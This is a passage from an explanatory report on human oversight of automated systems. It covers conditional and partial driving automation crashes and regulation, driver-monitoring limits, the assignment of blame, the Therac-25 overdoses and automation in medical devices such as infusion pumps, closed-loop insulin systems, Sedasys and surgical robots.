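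Critics also see a contradiction in the design. If the car can always bring itself safely to a stop, it does not need a driver for safety, and the manufacturer could call it Level 4 within its limits. If it cannot, the driver has to be a reliable backup, which is doubtful given the long tail of takeover times. Regulation 157 is mostly based on the first case. The driver's main job is then to continue the journey where the system would otherwise have to stop. This is a reasonable division of work, and a late response usually causes a delay instead of a crash.

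The contradiction returns when the system fails without detecting the failure. If the software misses an obstacle, it issues no transition demand, and a driver who is allowed to read will not see the obstacle either. Germany's Road Traffic Act shows how hard it is to assign responsibility in this case. It allows drivers to turn away from the traffic but requires them to take over when the system prompts them, and also when they should realise from "obvious circumstances" that it can no longer handle the situation. A driver watching a film would notice a burst tyre but not a missed road sign. If a court expected the driver to notice the sign, it would be unclear how far drivers could rely on the law's permission to look away.

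Neither side has decisive evidence. Few people have bought Level 3 cars, and those cars have mostly driven themselves in slow traffic, so the crash record cannot yet show whether they are safer than Level 2 cars or manual driving. The case for Level 3 is strongest at low speed and when the car can predict the handover. It weakens as speed rises, because the car has to see further and a stopped car is a greater hazard.

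### Where drivers can use it

Germany and Japan apply Regulation 157. The United States and China are outside the treaty behind it and make their own rules.

| Country | Legal position | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | National law has allowed Level 3 since 2017, with approval for each system | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot from 2022, approved for up to 95 km/h since December 2024. BMW's system for the 7 Series from 2024, up to 60 km/h |
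| Japan | National law has allowed Level 3 since April 2020 | Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons from March 2021 with a system for heavy motorway traffic |
| China | The government approves individual models for set roads | Two models in December 2025, from Changan (up to 50 km/h in Chongqing) and BAIC's Arcfox (up to 80 km/h in Beijing), run by fleet operators |
| United States | No national approval. States decide whether drivers may use it | Mercedes-Benz gained permission in Nevada and California in 2023, for up to 40 mph on certain motorways |

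China was still moving towards Level 3 while some Western manufacturers were pulling back. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to produce. General Motors, by contrast, has announced a car for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways.

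The commercial problem comes largely from the safety rules. A Level 3 car needs extra sensors and backup brakes and steering to keep driving safely while the driver gets ready to take over, yet owners could at first use Level 3 only in motorway traffic jams. Mercedes has put more effort into a Level 2 system that also steers through city streets, costs less and works on far more roads.

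## Drivers who supervise partial automation, 2016 to 2026

Far more people drive Level 2 cars than Level 3 cars, and a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time. The first fatal US crash of a Level 2 car happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when a lorry turned across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, estimated that the lorry had been in view for at least seven seconds.

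### From Williston to Mountain View

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the small turning forces their hands put on the steering wheel. On the Williston trip, it was on for 37 minutes and detected those forces for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The driver may have held the wheel for longer, since a hand can rest on it without turning it, but the car kept driving without any better evidence that he was paying attention.

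Fortune (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, said the system had given the driver "far too much leeway" to attend to other things. In 2017 the board asked six carmakers to find a better way to tell whether drivers were engaged, and to prevent their systems from working on unsuitable roads. The NTSB can only make recommendations. Tesla had not replied two years later.

In March 2018 another Tesla driver, the Apple engineer Walter Huang, died after a crash on a motorway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered his Model X left into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp. The car accelerated to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier without giving a collision alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The Associated Press reported that Huang was playing a game on his phone.

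In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB attributed the Mountain View crash to both Autopilot's steering and the distracted driver's failure to respond. Autopilot created the hazard by steering the car out of its lane six or seven seconds before the impact, whereas at Williston it had missed a hazard that someone else created. The driver, Huang, was distracted even though he had told relatives that the car had steered towards the same barrier before.

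Most drivers in such crashes seem to have had time to act. In April 2024 NHTSA reported on 109 Autopilot crashes with enough data to show when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. The figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time.

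### Uber's test car in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber was still developing the car's self-driving software, and the operator in the driver's seat had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

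| Time left | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches the label between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Labels her a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Labels her "other" again and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
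| 1.2 s | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back from braking | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car | |
| 0.02 s | | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose someone is 4 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Two positions a second apart are enough to predict that she will reach the lane in about three seconds. With only one, the software cannot calculate her speed. It assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary, and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lanes. After each change of label, it therefore restarted its prediction, usually with the wrong assumption. The software also made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing (Fortune, 2019).

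Uber had added the delay before braking because its software raised many false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph before it hit Herzberg, mostly because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. Had it braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph.

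Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the phone's records. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down if she had been watching the road, and gave her failure to watch it as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car and rarely checked the videos that would have shown what the remaining operator was doing.

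The driver's inattention and the software's design should be judged separately. She could have seen a person in the road for most of the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so she could have prevented it. But the software also left her to respond in the last 1.2 seconds, and drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. Nobody could count on her to prevent the crash in that time, even if she had been watching the road until then.

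### Two Fords and three stopped cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, eight days apart. Both were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB investigated the crashes together.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
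|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph, limit 70 | 72.4 mph, limit 45 |
| Vehicles in the lane | One, possibly because its driver was drunk | Two, one broken down and one helping |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None recorded by driver or car | None recorded by driver or car |
| Clear view of the hazard | About 12 s | About 5 s at most |
| Ford driver | Looking mainly at the navigation screen | Drunk, probably using a phone |
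| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped cars and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking. Hands-free BlueCruise nevertheless worked at up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, only the separate emergency braking system could have stopped the car automatically, and Ford told investigators it would not expect that system to recognise a stopped car at motorway speed at night. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

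The drivers were therefore the only reliable protection. Their time to react depended on how far ahead they could see and how much distance they needed to stop. Assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the worked example near the beginning, the San Antonio driver could have waited about 9.5 seconds after the stopped Honda came into view before braking and still have avoided it. In Philadelphia, where the road curved, the driver had at most 2.8 seconds. At the 45 mph speed limit, she would have had 6.5 seconds.

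In both cities a car ahead had just swerved around the obstacle. The witness in San Antonio estimated that she changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, so the Honda did not suddenly appear from behind her car. In Philadelphia a Hyundai Genesis swerved, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. Two seconds before the impact, the Ford's sensors recorded a moving car, probably the Genesis, just beyond the stopped vehicles and one lane over. The recording starts only then, so nobody knows how long the Genesis had blocked the view.

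This uncertainty makes it harder to judge who could have prevented the crash. If the Genesis moved aside two seconds before the impact, even a sober driver at 72 mph could not have stopped in time, though she might have steered away. The NTSB thought an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the stopped cars. The San Antonio crash is clearer because the driver could see the road for long enough to react but spent most of the last five seconds looking at a screen.

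### Is it enough to watch the driver's eyes?

BlueCruise gave an alert when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, although he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2.

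A driver could avoid every alert under this rule without meaning to, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2. That driver would spend 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere, and at 74.7 mph the car would travel 160 metres during each look away. Drivers also tend to miss rare hazards when they glance briefly. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people shown road scenes briefly missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained one.

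A better rule would fix part of this. Tests by Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, require an alert when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have met that threshold. It is harder to know whether another alert would have saved the other driver, who had already received two in half a minute and looked back at the road only for a while after each.

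The Philadelphia driver defeated the camera in another way. It recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but its one photograph shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a colleague look at a phone in the same position in another Mach-E, and the system consistently classed him as looking at the road. A camera that also recognised phones could catch this, and Euro NCAP tests for it.

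A camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle expects the car to deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo and elsewhere, 76 people on a test track supervised a car that drove very reliably for about half an hour before it failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it.

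People on a test track know the researchers won't let them come to serious harm, so they may have waited longer than they would on a motorway. Still, 28 per cent is a high rate for people who met every condition a driver monitoring system checks. Victor and his colleagues concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act, so gaze monitoring is not enough by itself, though it can catch drivers like the one in San Antonio.

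The Xiaomi crash in Anhui shows that a late warning adds little. The driver reacted quickly to the alert but still hit the barrier, whereas neither Ford driver got any useful warning of the obstacle. Victor's results suggest that some drivers in the Xiaomi driver's position would have waited for the car to slow down even if they had seen the barriers early.

Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, described a 2024 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Drivers in the study learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which to do other things. Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centring because "I will get distracted".

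A different approach is to give drivers something to do. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of steering assistants that share control with the driver, keep the car less exactly in the centre of the lane and need less force to override. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, and they stay more engaged. Like haptic shared control, this works only if their hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise also allowed drivers to make small steering corrections, but neither driver was doing so before the crashes.

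### The case for partial automation

People who drive manually also look at their phones, drink and fall asleep. A car that keeps its lane and its distance while they do so may prevent crashes, and it gives a driver who does pay attention a backup. Tesla's figures seem to support this. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and one per 702,000 miles for American cars in general.

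Much of the sixfold difference in crash rates between Teslas with and without Autopilot could come from the roads they are driven on. Suppose that drivers have one crash per 2 million miles on motorways and one per 500,000 miles elsewhere, and that automation makes no difference. If people drive 95 per cent of their automated miles on motorways but only 25 per cent of their manual miles, they will have one crash per 1.7 million automated miles and one per 600,000 manual miles, a nearly threefold difference due entirely to the roads.

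Drivers choose when to use Autopilot, and they take over when the situation gets difficult. The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla crash figures for road type and driver age, and most of Autopilot's apparent safety advantage disappeared. Comparing Teslas with American cars in general has further problems, because Teslas are newer than average and the national figure comes from government records instead of the cars' own data.

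In 2017 NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company added automatic steering. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later obtained the data through a lawsuit and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records from before and after the change. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. That subset was small and may not have been typical, so this figure is unreliable too.

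General Motors said in October 2025 that its customers had driven 700 million miles with its hands-free system without a reported crash attributed to the technology. That claim depends on how crashes are attributed. If a car fails to detect a stopped vehicle and its driver fails to brake, someone has to decide whether to attribute the crash to the technology.

Insurers can avoid relying on carmakers' counts by comparing cars with and without the equipment. IIHS did this in 2024 with Nissan and BMW models and found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems such as emergency braking. It concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. But the comparison includes miles driven with the system off, so it could easily miss a benefit. If drivers used the system for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes on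 those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 5 per cent. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers working with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that emergency braking prevented 46 per cent of crashes in which the equipped car struck the one ahead in 2015 to 2017 models, and 52 per cent in 2021 to 2023 models. The driver still does the driving, so emergency braking avoids most of the supervision problem. Anyone arguing for Level 2 automation has to show that it adds a benefit beyond emergency braking.

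At least one insurer has set its prices as if there is such a benefit. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade offered Tesla owners about half the usual price per mile for miles driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 system for city streets and motorways. But prices also reflect competition for customers, so the discount is weaker evidence than a published comparison of claims.

American crash reports cannot settle the question either. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum two weeks later and of the Philadelphia crash from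 the NTSB after a month. A carmaker that learns of fewer of its crashes will therefore report fewer and look safer. The reports also omit the miles driven with the systems on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

The evidence is too weak to show whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. There is clearer evidence that drivers more often do things unrelated to driving when the system is on, and that the system sometimes fails while they are doing them.

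### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, prompt the driver to look back at the road after about five seconds at most, and escalate the warnings if the driver does not respond. It must also be able to bring itself to a stop. Drivers who repeatedly fail to respond lose the use of the system for the rest of the journey. Manufacturers must report serious incidents and may not describe the system misleadingly. Later amendments allow the car to start some manoeuvres itself.

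The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not any automation is on. It also requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash.

Euro NCAP cannot ban a car from sale, but manufacturers want its top ratings, and its tests are stricter in some respects. They call for an alert after the driver has looked away for three seconds, compared with Ford's five. They also check how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h, and how it responds when a car ahead moves aside to reveal another vehicle two or three seconds away. The second situation is close to what may have happened in Philadelphia.

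The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems or for driver monitoring. Homendy complained that an American car can earn a five-star safety rating without any collision-prevention technology. In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better recording of crashes and driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and recognises phones. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding. NHTSA had removed a planned rule on recording automation data from its agenda in 2025.

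One American rule should help even if the driver does nothing. From September 2029, most new cars must have emergency braking that avoids hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day or night. Between 62 and 90 mph the brakes must come on, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB estimated that a car at 74 mph that started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Based on one study of rear-end crashes, hitting it at that speed instead of 74 mph would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If the car in Philadelphia had been travelling at the speed limit, the rule would have required it to avoid the crash.

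European rules are designed more to keep drivers attentive, while the American braking rule is designed more to compensate for inattention. Victor's results support having both, because some attentive drivers will still wait too long to intervene.

### Who absorbs the blame

After such failures, the human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that control in an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, but courts and newspapers still look for the person who was nominally in charge, who may have had little real control. One of her examples was Air France 447, and the dispute over the Ethiopian crew's engine power raises the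 same issue.

The Tempe case partly fits her description. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge the people at Uber who had approved the delay before braking, disabled Volvo's system or removed the second operator.

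But Vasquez had more control than Elish's phrase suggests. Her job was to watch the road, and according to the NTSB she could probably have prevented the death by doing so. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show and said she was reading work messages on another phone, but that would also have taken her eyes off the road. The stronger complaint is that the law addressed her failure but not Uber's decisions, including the decision to put her alone in a car that it knew would sometimes fail.

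We can judge how much blame is fair by the information, time and means a person had. The San Antonio driver had more than enough time to see the Honda, so it is fair to hold him partly responsible. But he could not have learned from the manual that the cruise control would ignore a stopped car at his speed. The Philadelphia driver's responsibility is clearer because she was drunk, and Pennsylvania charged her with homicide by vehicle while under the influence. The NTSB still listed Ford's failure to limit her speed among the causes.

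At first, courts treated Tesla's drivers much as Arizona had treated Vasquez. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. That year, two California juries found for Tesla in civil cases over other Autopilot crashes.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The driver's Tesla, on Autopilot, had gone through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash. The jury set compensation at $129 million,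 of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a carmaker can share the blame even when the driver made an obvious mistake. Prosecuting a driver gives the carmaker little reason to improve its monitoring, whereas a company that may have to pay for part of each failure has a reason to find out how its customers actually supervise the car.

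## Medical devices and the clinician's chance to intervene, 1985 to 2026

The operator of a radiotherapy machine sits outside a shielded room and, unlike a driver who can see the road, depends on a screen, a camera and an intercom. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

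### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. Firing the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons was dangerous because the target was then not in the beam's path.

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. Most treatments used X-rays, so this was a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen. She typed fast, and her speed exposed a race condition, a software fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which several processes finish. Leveson and Turner trace it through the program:

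1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the software recorded that data entry was complete. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The software checked for corrections only during the first part of those eight seconds. It missed the change to electrons and kept the X-ray settings.
3. A separate part of the software did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
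4. Nothing in the software compared the two settings. The screen showed an electron treatment and the words "beam ready".

The prescription was for 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. No operator could have stopped the beam in that time. Afterwards, the console wrongly indicated an underdose, showing 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low.

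The machine classified the fault as a minor pause, so the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P", and she did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit him. Leveson and Turner confirm that the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. The operator learned he was in trouble when he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

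Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same quick correction with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and then moaning. She ran in after a single burst, but this patient also died. A working intercom might have spared the earlier patient his second burst, but it could not have prevented the first one.

Operators also had some reason to press "P". *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes an operator involved in one of the overdoses, who testified that the machine often stopped, usually because of a low dose rate. Her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The software allowed five restarts in a row. In November 1985 Canadian regulators had asked AECL to make such faults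 force a full reset, but AECL instead reduced the limit to three.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault but had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, new classes made so many odd corrections that fuses sometimes blew three times a week, but nobody was hurt. AECL had dropped many of these protections from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. The contrast between the two machines strongly supports Bainbridge's rule that very fast failures need an automatic response.

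Hospitals and the manufacturer had months between accidents in which to intervene, but the hospitals lacked information. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns and that there were apparently no similar cases, although AECL had investigated an overdose in Ontario the previous summer. The fault came to light because Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, worked with the operator and practised typing as she did until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

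### New screens in the operating theatre

An anaesthetist stands beside the patient and often has minutes to act, so attention is more often the difficulty than time. For *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed 22 procedures, mostly heart operations using a heart-lung machine, after a new computer system for monitoring patients arrived. The system tended to create extra work when the doctors were busiest.

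*Behind Human Error* (1994), a book that also covers this research, explains why. The system had replaced a set of separate instruments with one screen, on which windows could hide one another and doctors had to go through menus to find related readings. Doctors need more readings when a patient is in trouble, so they had more menus to go through at those times. They coped by settling on one fixed layout and adjusting the system only in quiet periods, and so gave up much of the flexibility its designers had meant to offer.

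The same book describes incidents with a device that regulated the flow of heart and blood-pressure drugs during surgery. The doctor set a rate, and the device counted drops and adjusted the flow. It had three buttons, a small display and frequent alarms that could describe the same fault in different words. In several operations it delivered a drug while the doctors thought it was off, because someone had assembled it wrongly or it had failed. The doctors saw the patient's condition change but did not suspect the device, and they treated the change with other drugs. No patient came to harm.

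These rescues succeeded without a correct diagnosis. An anaesthetist who can measure blood pressure and has drugs to correct it can keep a patient safe for some time without knowing the cause, much as the crew of Air France 447 could have kept flying safely.

### A day's dose in an hour

A pump that works perfectly can also deliver a fatal dose if someone programs it wrongly. In July 2006 a woman with cancer left a clinic in Edmonton, Canada, with a portable pump that should have given her 5,250 milligrams of the drug fluorouracil over four days. The solution came to about 115 millilitres, so the correct rate was

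*115.2 ml / 96 hours = 1.2 ml per hour*

The nurse calculated the volume for one day, 28.8 millilitres, and entered it as the hourly rate without dividing it by 24. The pump emptied in four hours, and the woman died about three weeks later.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada investigated the incident. The pharmacy's label gave both the daily and the hourly figure, so the nurse could see 28.8 on it and take that as confirmation. A second nurse checked the rate but missed the error. No alarm could help, because the pump was running as programmed. There were four hours in which to stop the infusion, but the patient was away from the clinic and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

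Many newer pumps store rate limits for a library of drugs and either block a rate outside them or give a warning. A firm limit would probably have stopped this error. Softer limits, which a nurse can override, add to the already very high number of alarms in a hospital. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every alarm from the heart monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two patients on a 12-hour shift would hear one about every four minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers examined, 89 per cent were false.

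Alarm fatigue is clinicians' tendency to respond late, turn alarms down or ignore them after hearing too many false ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and the patient died in 80 of them. Hospitals reported most of these cases voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher. Removing alarms that need no response leaves nurses more time for the rest. Telling them to take every alarm seriously would not help much when nine in ten are false.

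### Insulin delivery by feedback

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, within hours, and too much can make a person unconscious. A hybrid closed-loop system automates part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, software predicts how it will change, and a pump gives more or less insulin. The system is "hybrid" because the user still has to enter meals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016.

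Injected insulin is slow. It takes perhaps 15 minutes to begin working, has its strongest effect after an hour or more and goes on acting for several hours. The sensor also lags some minutes behind the blood. The software therefore has to keep track of insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. Leaving out food and background needs,

*predicted glucose = current glucose − active insulin × effect per unit*

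Suppose a user's glucose is a healthy 7 mmol/L, two units of insulin are still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. The predicted glucose is 2.0, well below the 3.9 threshold for low blood glucose. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. It can stop the background supply, but if that is one unit an hour, withholding two units takes two hours. Sugar works in about 15 minutes, but the user has to eat it. The pump can therefore predict low glucose without being able to prevent it, and has to wake the user if they are asleep.

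When the 670G lost its sensor signal, or had been giving insulin at its highest or lowest permitted rate for too long, it sounded an alarm and eventually returned to a preset rate. This handover is much less dangerous than a car's. The preset rate does not adjust to current glucose, but people with ordinary pumps sleep on such a rate every night, so a user who slept through the alarm would usually be no worse off than they were.

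The frequent requests also led some users to abandon the automatic mode. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults who started on the 670G and reported in 2020 that 30 per cent had stopped using that mode within six months. Later systems need fewer finger-prick tests and leave automatic mode less often.

The benefits of closed-loop insulin delivery are well established. In a 2019 trial of a later system, Control-IQ, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people to the closed loop or to a pump and sensor without it. After six months, the closed-loop group spent 71 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61 per cent, while the other group stayed at 59 per cent. The difference came to about 2.6 hours a day, and the closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose. One person in that group developed ketoacidosis after the tube that carries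 insulin into the body failed, a fault the software could not correct.

Recalls show other ways for the loop to fail. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA had 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors read too low, a fault it said was potentially linked to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. Many of those users had no automatic pump. In a closed loop, such a sensor would make the pump withhold insulin that the user needs. A user who checked the display would see the same wrong number, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept seeing the wrong position.

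These counts cannot invalidate the trial results, because nobody knows how many injuries the same people would have had with manual dosing. They do suggest that users need a second source of information, such as a finger-prick test, whenever symptoms and readings disagree.

### Sedasys and the anaesthetist next door

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing quickly, so in the United States an anaesthesia professional often gives it. The machine tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. It would not raise the dose if the patient did not respond, and it stopped the drug if oxygen or breathing fell too far.

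In a trial of 1,000 adults published in 2011, patients sedated with Sedasys scored about a quarter as high as those given ordinary sedation on a measure combining the depth and length of drops in oxygen. Adverse events affected 5.8 per cent of the Sedasys group and 8.7 per cent of the comparison group. But the comparison group received older sedatives from the examining team, so the trial did not test the machine against an anaesthetist using propofol, whom it was meant to replace in routine cases.

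The FDA refused to approve the sedation machine in 2010, then approved it in 2013 for use only in healthy adults and with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. In March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling the machine because sales were poor. Anaesthetists had campaigned against it, and some doctors wanted deeper sedation than it could provide. It is hard to say which mattered most. Requiring a professional nearby was sensible, because the machine could stop the drug but could not open a blocked airway. The requirement also reduced the savings that might have persuaded hospitals to buy the machine.

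### Robots that surgeons steer

Most surgical robots leave the surgeon in continuous control. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy that resembles the SAE driving levels.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Guides or limits a tool | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
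| 3 | Proposes plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes and carries out medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

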